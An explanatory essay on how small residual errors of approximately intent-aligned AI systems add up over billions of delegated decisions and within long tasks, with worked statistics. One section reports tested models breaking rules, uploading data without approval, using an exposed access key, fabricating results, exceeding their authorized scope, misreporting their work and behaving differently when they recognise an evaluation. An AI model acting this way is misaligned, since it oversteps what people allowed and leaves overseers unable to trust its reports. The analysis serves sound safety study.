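# Approximate intent alignment and the accumulation of small errors across many delegated decisions

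## What approximate intent alignment means and why scale raises a question about it

An AI system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the system acts, such as a household, a company or a ministry. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this definition in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He contrasted an intent-aligned system with one whose aims conflict with humanity's, such as a system that aims for a future with a great many paperclips.

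No existing system fits the definition of intent alignment perfectly, but several come close enough that people hand them work. "Approximate intent alignment" refers to this condition. The system then makes choices that its principal does not make again or check in full. Each such choice is a delegated decision, and the gap between what the system does and what the principal would have wanted is the residual divergence. A single divergence may be too small for anyone to notice, but the definition does not settle the combined effect of these divergences over billions of decisions and many years.

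### Trying and succeeding

The definition concerns only motive. Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, lack some fact about the world, or know too little about the employer's tastes to see that a side effect is bad. Suppose the assistant buys apples, believing the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned in Christiano's sense, because the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted. Learning that the employer prefers oranges would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

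Christiano defined intent alignment narrowly to separate the problem of giving a powerful system the right motive from the problem of making it good at its job. A capable system with the wrong aims seems far more likely to cause a catastrophe than a well-meaning one that makes mistakes. Other researchers have objected that the division can mislead, because it counts helping people understand their own values, or protecting those values from manipulation, as a matter of competence, which can make this work look less urgent than it is. The objection has some force for small errors, since losing money leaves a principal just as badly off whether the cause is an honest mistake or a bad motive.

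Christiano concedes that neither half of the definition is precise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system. The training objective does not settle this, because a system may end up pursuing something else, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but people spend much of their lives pursuing other things. "What the principal wants" is even harder to define, because people often have no settled view until somebody asks them.

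### Where the remaining error comes from

Developers cannot write down everything that people want. They train a system on a limited set of examples and judgements, and it then meets situations that the set does not include. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI asks for models that use good judgement where their instructions do not address the situation, while staying faithful to human intent. Judgement about unstated wishes will sometimes be wrong. The system could ask, but every question takes some of the principal's attention, and an assistant that asked about everything would hand the work back to the principal. Even a perfectly motivated system would let some errors through, because preventing them would burden the principal more than the errors would.

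An invented example helps to sort the errors. A household tells an AI purchasing assistant to buy what the household would have bought, and the assistant tends to spend slightly more than the household would have chosen to pay. There are three possible explanations:

- **A slightly wrong motive.** Training has left the assistant with some inclination to close a sale quickly, alongside its inclination to serve the household.
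- **A wrong belief about what the principal wants.** The assistant thinks the household cares more about brand names than it does.
- **Plain incompetence.** The assistant knows what the household wants and misses the cheaper listing.

Only the wrong motive, the inclination to close sales, is a failure of intent alignment in the strict sense. These problems may all produce the same receipts, but they need different remedies. Better search skills would fix the missed listings, but they wouldn't remove that inclination and might even help the assistant act on it. Correcting a wrong belief about brand names requires information that only the household has.

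Motive and belief are also harder to separate than the list implies. Suppose a system infers what people want from their behavior, but starts from bad assumptions about how people behave. It may conclude that they want something almost entirely unlike what they really want, and then pursue that diligently. There is no agreement on whether such a system is badly mistaken about its principal or is simply pursuing something else.

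OpenAI's older Model Spec listed "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" as separate risks, but the new version groups both under failures that originate with the model. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he would have kept them apart. Keeping them apart is better for working out which errors will shrink as models become more capable.

### How close current systems come

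Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, OpenAI tested it on real coding tasks that its employees had given to an earlier model. In about 1 in 400 tasks, Sol did something that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to overeagerness to finish the task and an overly permissive reading of instructions. The overeagerness looks like a fault of motive and the permissive reading like a fault of belief, so the rate probably includes both kinds of error.

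The rate of 1 in 400 describes the ordinary work of one company's staff, and the same model can behave quite differently on a demanding test. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks and found that it broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated. METR also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol was about 11.3 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR considered neither number robust.

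Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did better. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. The size of that sample also gives some idea of how much work people already delegate, since the tasks came from inside a single company. At a rate of 1 in 400, 54,000 tasks would contain about 135 objectionable actions, and a million tasks about 2,500. (The flags and the earlier rate may not count the same behaviour, so halving the 1 in 400 to get a figure for Astra would be a guess.)

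In late September 2026, however, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended, without checking back, to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on telling the user about its work.

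According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain also said the company had made progress on "laziness", a model's tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult, but had to weigh greater persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Here the persistence that makes a model worth delegating to also leads it to exceed what its principal allowed, which is one reason to doubt that making models more useful will also remove the remaining divergence.

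OpenAI kept the underlying model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it plans to look for the root cause, train with rewards for the correct behaviour and build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base. The press accounts rest largely on one report in *The Wall Street Journal* and give no rates, so they do not show how far the model fell short of the standard.

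In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as a model for users' hardest projects. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. According to the highlights of this one relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. Mowshowitz considers the similar scores a loss of ground because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. The scores cannot confirm that forecast. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising an evaluation than GPT-6 Astra had, and a model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test.

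Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a near miss by an unreleased OpenAI agent. The agent was asked to name lakes larger than 5 million square metres and give a browser citation for the answer. It found the right lakes but could not supply the citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. This satisfied the wording of the request but defeated its purpose, which was to let somebody check the answer. In a second case from the same disclosure, which is harder to call a near miss, a model looking up earnings figures for a Californian county used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures, and invented them.

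Other errors can occur even when a model's motives are good. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" when the model assisted teams of scientists. The model brought in literature that was only superficially relevant, and it consistently overestimated how new minor variations on existing work were.

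A low rate of bad behaviour does not by itself establish a good motive. A system that behaves acceptably in 399 tasks out of 400 may be trying to help and occasionally failing, or it may be pursuing something else that usually coincides with helping. Mowshowitz, for example, thought GPT-6 Astra was "pretty misaligned". The question about small errors is whether such a system is good enough even if the more favourable reading is correct.

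### How good the alignment has to be

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesised slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. It would happen without a machine revolt or any single disaster. People would keep delegating because each decision to delegate made sense at the time, and institutions that once needed human workers, taxpayers and citizens would need them less.

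One natural response is that intent alignment would prevent this, since people whose AI systems were trying to do what they wanted could direct those systems to protect their interests. Assessing this response requires deciding how good the alignment must be. If "aligned" means having flawless motives, no system in use qualifies, and one that did would still make errors of belief and competence. If it means that users are mostly satisfied, the claim depends on what happens to the errors that users do not notice. A single firm might tolerate one objectionable action in 400 tasks. Whether a society could tolerate that rate after delegating most of its buying, lending and hiring depends on how the errors combine, which the rate alone does not show.

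Suppose that 100 million households each let a purchasing assistant make 100 purchases a year, at an average price of $20. That comes to 10 billion delegated decisions and $200 billion of spending a year. Suppose also that the assistant pays on average 2 cents more than the household would have paid, or 0.1% of the price. This difference varies widely between purchases, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $2, so some purchases cost a dollar or two more than the household would have paid and others cost less.

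The steady 2 cents is a systematic error, or bias, because its average over many decisions is not zero. The scatter around it is random error, which changes direction from one purchase to the next and averages zero. Because the scatter is a hundred times as large as the bias, a household cannot see the bias in any one receipt. The example deliberately includes no single purchase that could ruin anybody, so any serious harm has to come from the total.

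People who expect the errors to average out are thinking of random scatter, where overpayments on some purchases offset savings on others. A more cautious view is that some errors will remain, but people will correct them as households compare prices, competitors advertise and developers retrain the assistant. The pessimistic view is that errors build up faster than anyone corrects them, and overall outcomes drift away from what people want. Each view could be true of a different part of the error.

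Errors can build up in two ways. In accumulation, separate errors add together and none changes the size of the next. If the assistant overspends by a constant 2 cents per purchase, a household loses $20 over a decade, the price of one purchase. In compounding, earlier errors make later ones larger or more likely. The assistant might treat its own past purchases as evidence of what the household is willing to pay, and so aim a little higher each year. If the overspend doubled annually, after ten doublings it would be more than $20 per purchase, and the assistant would be paying twice what the household wanted.

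## Random, systematic and shared errors: when averaging works

Averaging removes random error, such as the $2 scatter in the assistant's purchases, but leaves systematic error, such as its 2-cent bias. How much averaging helps depends on the number of purchases and on whether the scatter in one household's purchases is independent of the scatter in another's.

### How bias overtakes noise

Call the bias b, the standard deviation of the scatter s, and the number of decisions N. Each decision adds b to the total, so the biases sum to Nb. The random parts partly cancel. If they are independent, so that the error in one purchase carries no information about the error in another, their variances add (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). The total then has a variance of Ns², and a standard deviation of s√N. After N decisions the total error is therefore

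Nb, give or take s√N.

Quadrupling the number of purchases quadruples the total bias but only doubles the noise, so the total bias eventually exceeds the noise, however small the bias per purchase. The two are equal when Nb = s√N, or N = (s/b)². With a bias of 2 cents per purchase and a scatter of $2, that is 100², or 10,000 purchases.

One household, at 100 purchases a year, needs a century to make 10,000 purchases. In a single year it loses $2 to the bias, with $20 of noise. Even if it knew what it would otherwise have paid, it could not tell from a year's receipts whether the assistant was biased towards spending or had just been unlucky. The 100 million households together make 10,000 purchases about every half-minute. Over the year they lose $200 million to the bias, with only $0.2 million of noise. An auditor with a sample of about 40,000 purchases would have a good chance of detecting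 the bias, if somebody could establish what the households would otherwise have paid.

The $200 million a year is 0.1% of what all the households spend, just as the $2 is 0.1% of one household's $2,000. Adding households makes the total loss more certain but no larger for each household. The total matters more to whoever receives the money. If most of it went to one retailer, that would be a considerable gain for the retailer, even though no customer would miss the $2.

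The square-root rule requires that no single error be large enough to dominate the sum and that the errors be independent. The example meets the first condition by design, because it describes a low-stakes setting, in which no small set of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long period does. Independence is much harder to assume when every household uses the same assistant.

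### When errors move together

Correlation measures how far two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for perfect agreement (negative values mean that they move in opposite directions). Suppose that the errors in any two purchases have a correlation of r. The variance of the total then includes a contribution from every pair of purchases as well as from every single one, and it becomes

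Ns² (1 + (N − 1)r).

When r is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier result. When r is 0.01, a plot of one error against another would show no visible pattern. But 10 billion purchases form so many pairs that the term in brackets comes to about 100 million. Its square root is 10,000, so the noise in the national total rises from $0.2 million to about $2 billion.

| | Purchases | Total bias | Noise if errors are independent | Noise if r = 0.01 |
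|---|---|---|---|---|
| One household, one year | 100 | $2 | $20 | $28 |
| One household, a century | 10,000 | $200 | $200 | $2,010 |
| 10,000 households, one year | 1 million | $20,000 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| All households, one year | 10 billion | $200 million | $0.2 million | $2 billion |

The single household would hardly notice the correlation in its first year, when it raises the noise from $20 to $28. Across the whole country, the correlation adds far more error than every other source, including the bias. For large N the noise is close to sN√r, so it grows in proportion to the number of purchases, as the bias does, and the bias never overtakes it. About 20 cents of noise per purchase remains however many households join. Ten billion purchases with this correlation average out no better than 100 independent ones would. A correlation of only 0.0001 would be enough to make the noise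 as large as the bias.

A correlation of 0.01 could easily arise. Suppose that households buy 50 types of product in equal numbers, and that the assistant misjudges each type by its own fixed amount, such as by paying too much for detergent and finding unusually good deals on batteries. These fixed misjudgements account for half the variance in its errors, and luck accounts for the rest. The errors in two detergent purchases then have a correlation of 0.5, while the errors in a detergent purchase and a battery purchase have a correlation of zero. About one pair of purchases in 50 involves the same type of product, so the average correlation, which is the only correlation the formula uses, is 0.01.

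The $2 billion is what someone could predict before knowing which misjudgements a particular model has. Once the model is trained and in use, every copy has the same ones. If they fall one standard deviation on the expensive side, the average purchase costs 22 cents too much instead of 2, and households lose $2.2 billion a year. If they fall as far on the cheap side, households save $1.8 billion. Although the misjudgements were unpredictable from outside the training process, they act as a bias for as long as the model stays in use, so the next year's purchases repeat the loss or saving instead of offsetting it.

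Replacing the model would help only if the new one made different mistakes. Using a single model for ten years leaves $20 billion of uncertainty in the total. Using a new model each year would leave about $6 billion if the models' misjudgements were unrelated, because their errors would partly cancel. Successive models from one developer probably fall between these cases, since they tend to share data and methods.

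The assumption that copies are identical is nearly true of at least some deployed systems. In 2024, responding to complaints that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason D. Clinton of Anthropic said that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same unchanging model file, a remark the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his blog. Sharing a file gives every copy the same tendencies, although their answers still vary because a model normally picks its words with some randomness and users phrase their requests differently.

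*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it wants its models to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like *policies* than individual choices", because many people with different intentions may send the same message. Anthropic therefore wants the model to imagine a thousand people asking, for instance, which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and to choose the response that is best across all of them. This passage is about the variety of people behind a request, not the accumulation of small errors. But a slightly wrong policy is wrong each time it applies, so copies of a model that follow it share a bias. The document also gives the possibility that errors will "compound or be duplicated across conversations" as one reason for the model to be wary of acting on its own judgement.

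Some direct evidence suggests that a model's leans persist from one run to the next. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 questions from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, five times each, at the setting that allowed the most randomness. Of the 47 questions that drew more than one usable answer, 40 drew the same answer every time. He also rewrote the questions as requests for personal advice and had the user mention living in one of 12 countries, from Sweden to Bangladesh. The tone of the advice changed a little, but its position did not shift measurably.

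Pourdavood's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and he deliberately chose questions on which countries disagree. A consistent position counts as residual divergence, and so as an error, only where a user would have wanted different advice. Still, repeated sampling would barely help on these questions, because the answers hardly vary from one sample to the next.

### Scatter in single answers and bias in the total

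Other tasks produce far more scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is haphazard. In most of their experiments they gave a fixed model the same task at least 30 times, changing the random seed and, in two of the tests, the worked examples that came before the question. They then compared the model's average answer with the correct one, which gave the bias, and measured how widely the separate answers spread around that average, which gave the variance. The error divides into two parts:

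error = bias² + variance.

A model's error is entirely bias if it chooses the same wrong option every time, but much of the error is variance if its choice changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues' main measure, which they call "error-incoherence", is the share of the total error that comes from variance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the openly available Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software that automatic tests could score, and questions about the model's own dispositions, such as whether it would accept changes to its training objectives. Across these tasks, the variance share rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions.

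Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so difficulty alone might have explained this pattern. To check, the researchers split the runs on each science question and each software repair at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had a clearly higher variance share than the shorter runs on the same question or repair, although their accuracy was about the same.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as model size increased. On the hardest questions, they became less consistent or stayed about the same, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a procedure that approaches the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. Larger versions reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned what to aim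 for sooner than how to get there reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when very capable systems fail at very complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They may be right about single tasks, which would be good news for anyone worried about systems coherently pursuing their own ends, but it doesn't follow that errors will average out over many tasks.

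The purchasing example shows why. In one purchase the squared bias is 0.0004 and the variance is 4 (both in squared dollars), so variance makes up 99.99% of the expected squared error. By Hägele and colleagues' measure, the assistant is almost perfectly incoherent. But over N independent purchases, the squared bias grows with N² and the variance only with N. In the national total for one year, variance makes up about one part in a million of the expected squared error and bias makes up the rest, although the assistant's behaviour has not changed.

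A tiny bias hidden under a lot of variance can add up to a large drift in the total, but large biases on individual questions can also add up to no drift if they point in opposite directions. Hägele and colleagues' method cannot show this cancellation because it squares each bias, which removes its sign. If an assistant always overpays for detergent and always gets a bargain on batteries, and these fixed misjudgements account for half its error, the method would put the bias share at one half. But a household that buys both products in similar amounts may end the year roughly even. On a multiple-choice test, the idea of direction hardly applies at all, since choosing B when the answer is C does not push anything in the world one way.

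Estimating the drift requires the signed average error across the decisions people delegate, weighted by how often each kind comes up. Hägele and colleagues did not try to measure this, and their tasks were not suited to it. They chose tasks with well-defined targets and believed that the training objectives matched what people wanted, with no meaningful mistake. They worry that where a training objective is slightly wrong, the bias from that mistake would come to dominate as other errors shrink. A shopping assistant trained on customer ratings might well be such a case, because selecting by an imperfect measure can push many errors in the same direction.

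### Voting and repairing the cause

If much of the error in a task is scatter, asking several times and combining the answers should help. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science test and averaging them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed where it was. They add that the method is impractical for many actions in the world, since an agent usually cannot put everything back and try again. (A purchasing assistant could compare ten plans before buying, but not buy ten times and keep the average.)

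*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when people apply voting to an error with a stable cause. The study gave AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba the same information in four file formats: plain text, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), and the structured data formats JSON and CSV. The tasks included medical questions and credit assessments. The format should not affect the decision, but in about 41% of cases the decision differed between at least two formats. When changing the format turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answers were concentrated in the structured formats, especially CSV.

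Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on two of their four datasets. Running the system three times on the same file and taking the majority decision lowered the share of cases with format-dependent decisions by 7.08 percentage points on average, though it slightly raised the share for Alibaba's system. Converting each document beforehand into the format that had worked best for that system and task lowered the share by 44.21 points.

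The comparison is biased towards conversion because it counts inconsistencies between formats, not mistakes. Once every document is in the same format, a system that was wrong in the same way every time would score perfectly. Accuracy is better evidence. On one dataset, OpenAI's system was right in 69.93% of cases when it read CSV files and in 98.67% when the researchers converted the same records to Markdown. The system reached the same decision in all three runs for only 14% of the CSV records, so a fixed misreading doesn't fully explain the errors, and voting could help. On this dataset, voting lowered the share of OpenAI's decisions that depended on format from about 29% to 16%, while conversion lowered it almost to zero.

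Voting would help less if a household's assistant misread unit prices in the same way every time. Even if the household asked for three recommendations and took the middle one, it would still overpay. Voting also makes the answers more consistent, which a user may take as a sign that they are right.

### Errors that different models share

Asking a different model seems a better way to escape a shared bias than asking the same one again, but it works only to the extent that the second model makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another, Helm. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the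 same wrong answer.

When two models on Helm both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Two Helm models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

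Some of this agreement arises because test writers try to make wrong options tempting. If one option is much more tempting than the others, people answering independently will also converge on it, so random choice is a weak baseline. It is harder to explain in this way why some pairs of models agreed more than others. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues report that Shashwat Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

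This probably conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that capable models often fail haphazardly, even though two haphazard models should not keep choosing the same wrong answer. The leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used consist mainly of questions that can be answered without long chains of action, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models erred more consistently on the easier questions of this kind. Haphazard failure is more common on hard, long tasks. If so, shared bias should be most common in the quick, routine decisions that people delegate most often. Neither group tested that directly.

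Kim and colleagues' third dataset comes closest to measuring the r in the formula. They had 20 models rate how well the résumé suited the job description in each of 1,800 pairs, and rated 450 of the pairs by hand. They took the human rating as correct and counted a model's difference from it as that model's error. The errors of two models on the same pair had a correlation of about 0.65.

With a correlation that high, an employer who averaged the ratings of 20 models would reduce the spread of the error by only 18%, compared with 78% for 20 independent raters. The true correlation may be somewhat lower. Suitability for a job is a matter of judgement, and a mistake by the human rater would count as an error by every model at once, which raises the measured correlation.

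It would be a mistake to put 0.65 straight into the sum over all purchases, because it concerns two models judging the same case. Most pairs of purchases involve different products. But the figure does suggest how little a choice of vendors might achieve. Suppose that every household used a different model, and that any two of them made errors with a correlation of 0.65 when they bought the same type of product and none when they bought different types. With 50 types, the average correlation would be 0.013, and the noise in the national total would be about $2.3 billion. That is no better than the earlier case, in which everyone used one assistant. (Nobody has measured this correlation for shopping, so the calculation only shows how the two numbers relate.)

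Shared errors also make one model less useful as a check on another. When Kim and colleagues graded models against the answers of a reference model, the scores of less accurate models were too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the reference model had made the same mistake. The inflation was often greater for models from the same company as the reference model.

### The comparison with people

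People share biases too. Shoppers see the same advertisements, loan officers attend the same courses, and whole professions have been wrong together. The same formula applies to them. If 100 million people doing their own shopping had errors with a correlation of 0.0001, their shared noise would be as large as the assistant's 2-cent bias.

This is a fair objection to comparing AI systems with an imagined population of independent, unbiased people. An employer may be glad to replace a purchasing clerk who overpays by 10 cents with an assistant that overpays by 2, even if the 2 cents recur in every office in the country. But the objection matters more to whether delegation is worthwhile than to whether the residual divergence adds up. The household example compares what the assistant pays with what the household would have paid, given its own habits and biases. An assistant that reproduced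 a household's weakness for brand names would not diverge from it in that respect. The 2 cents are in addition to whatever the household would have overpaid by itself.

There is little evidence on whether AI errors are more alike than human errors. Kim and colleagues compared models with random choice and did not give people the same tests. They cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. This suggests that AI errors may also be more alike, although similar creative answers are not the same as shared errors. Pourdavood's result is also indirect evidence. On questions that divide countries, one model leaned the same way for users in Stockholm and Dhaka, while human advisers in the two cities would presumably tend to lean differently.

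The case is stronger for copies of a single model, because they all run from the same file, and no two people are that alike. One advantage of a shared file over shared human habits is that a developer who finds the fault can correct it in every copy at once.

### Gains to some and losses to others

Averaging can make random errors nearly cancel in the total across households, but each household still bears its own. Suppose the assistant had no bias, only the $2 of independent scatter. Over a year, about half the households would overpay, by $16 on average, and the other half would save as much. The households that overpaid would lose some $800 million, four times what the bias takes in the original example, yet the total across all households would show almost no net loss.

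For shopping this matters little, provided that errors are independent from one purchase to the next. Good and bad purchases then gradually even out for the same household, and its noise falls from 1% of spending in one year ($20 on $2,000) to about 0.3% over a decade ($63 on $20,000). They don't even out if the same household keeps getting the same error because the assistant handles its language poorly or knows little about the shops in its district. Such a household could lose 1% every year while another gained 1%, and a national audit of the average would not detect either error.

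Zhang and colleagues found a case of this sort in their medical questions. Anthropic's system answered 55.43% of them correctly from Markdown files and 57.16% from JSON files, but its decisions differed between the two formats in 16.14% of cases. Many errors in one direction had cancelled many in the other, so the averages did not show them. On a credit dataset, Google's system predicted from a 50-year-old man's Markdown record that he would default, but predicted the opposite from the same record in JSON. A lender's overall approval rate might barely change with the format, but a man who is refused a loan is not helped when another applicant receives one in error.

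Shared errors make this worse because an applicant wrongly rejected by one firm is more likely to be rejected by the others. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms filling the same kind of job, each inviting the top quarter of applicants to interview. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. When each firm instead used a model picked at random from the researchers' set, about 20% of applicants got no interviews.

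Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and 20 competent human recruiters would also have agreed about them, so the 20% is not a count of mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Peng and Garg that applicants may even gain on average when firms use the same algorithm, because about as many people find work and those with offers have more firms to choose from. But the benefit goes to applicants the algorithm rates highly, and an applicant it wrongly marks down meets the same error at every firm.

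## How errors build up within one long delegated task

The purchases considered so far were independent, so paying too much for detergent didn't affect the price of the next pack of batteries. In many delegated tasks, however, each step relies on earlier ones. Suppose the household asks its assistant to plan a new kitchen and buy everything for it. If the assistant writes down the wrong length for a wall in the first hour, it may order cabinets that don't fit and then a worktop to match them. The harm from the mistake depends on how much work follows it and whether the assistant notices it along the way.

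### A fixed chance of failure at each step

In the simplest model of such a task, every step has the same chance e of going wrong, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the whole. The chance of getting through T steps is then

(1 − e)^T.

With e = 0.001, an assistant gets each step right 99.9% of the time. It completes 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time, 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, and 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time.

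Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same formula for the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success. At e = 0.001, the model has an even chance of completing 693 steps. Cutting e to 0.0001 raises that tenfold, to 6,931, although accuracy on a test of single steps would rise only from 99.9% to 99.99%. A household that wanted a 99% chance of success could give the first assistant (e = 0.001) only about 10 steps.

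The formula assumes that the chance of error stays constant, that errors are independent, and that nobody repairs them. The result depends most on the last assumption. If the assistant caught nine in ten of its own mistakes before they did harm, its chance of completing 1,000 steps would rise from 37% to 90%. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for the calculation and accept that real models sometimes correct themselves.

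### Whether the failure rate stays constant

METR's time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), provides data for checking the formula against more realistic work. METR timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and recorded how often AI agents completed them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that a model with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter.

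In this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs tasks no longer than about one-seventieth of its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a half-life of 59 minutes, so it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

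People's success rates fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. They may have been better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord also noted that the pattern could come from combining results from people of different ability.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) had refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard curve from the study of survival times whose shape parameter allows the failure rate to change during a task. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a falling one. The value was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this as evidence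 that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets.

Hamilton was more cautious because he had limited data and the Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's. The two curves nearly coincide for tasks that an agent completes about half the time, but they differ greatly at the level of reliability that most delegation requires. According to Ord, the tasks that an agent can complete 99% of the time are a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

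A more basic problem, which Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote, is that the failure rate can fall across a set of tasks without falling within any of them. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a failure rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 1%. Over the first 100 steps, about 36% of attempts fail. Over the next 100, only 25% of the remaining attempts fail. The agent is no more reliable on either kind of task, but most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed.

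Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates plotted against task length cannot separate these explanations, however much data METR collects. Running the same task more than once can separate them, under certain assumptions. The test compares the chance of completing a one-hour task twice with the chance of completing a two-hour task once. The two chances are equal if the failure rate is constant, but if the rate falls as the task goes on, the two-hour run is more likely to succeed because failure is less likely in its second hour than in its first.

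For five frontier models in METR's older data, Zhao found the reverse. The models were more likely to succeed at both of two short tasks than at one task twice as long, which suggests that failure rates rise during a task. In METR's newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Zhao's comparison also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued, but it may be a different and harder task. Settling the matter would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths. For now, METR's data do not support relying on an agent to become less likely to fail as it works.

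### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Research on imitation learning gives one reason why the failure rate might rise. An imitation learner copies recorded examples of an expert doing a task. These examples seldom include the situations that a learner's mistakes create, because the expert seldom gets into them. For example, an assistant trained on the orders of careful shoppers has never seen an order with two dishwashers. If it orders a second dishwasher by accident, it may infer that the household has two kitchens and buy another sink.

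Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded this effect in 2010. Suppose the task has T steps, and the learner errs with probability e at each step while it is in familiar situations. In the worst case, its first error takes it into a situation the examples do not cover, and it gets every later step wrong too. The first error can happen at any of the T steps, and on average half the task remains when it does, so the expected number of wrong steps is about eT²/2 when e is small. If the learner recovered after each error, the expected number would be only eT.

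With e = 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the learner that recovers at once makes 0.1 errors on average, and the learner that never recovers makes about 5. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the first figure to 0.2 and nearly quadruples the second to about 19. At 1,000 steps, the learner that recovers makes 1 error on average and the one that never recovers makes about 368. Growth has slowed by then because the number of errors cannot exceed the number of steps. These are worst-case figures, and a real learner may do much better by luck or because unfamiliar situations resemble familiar ones.

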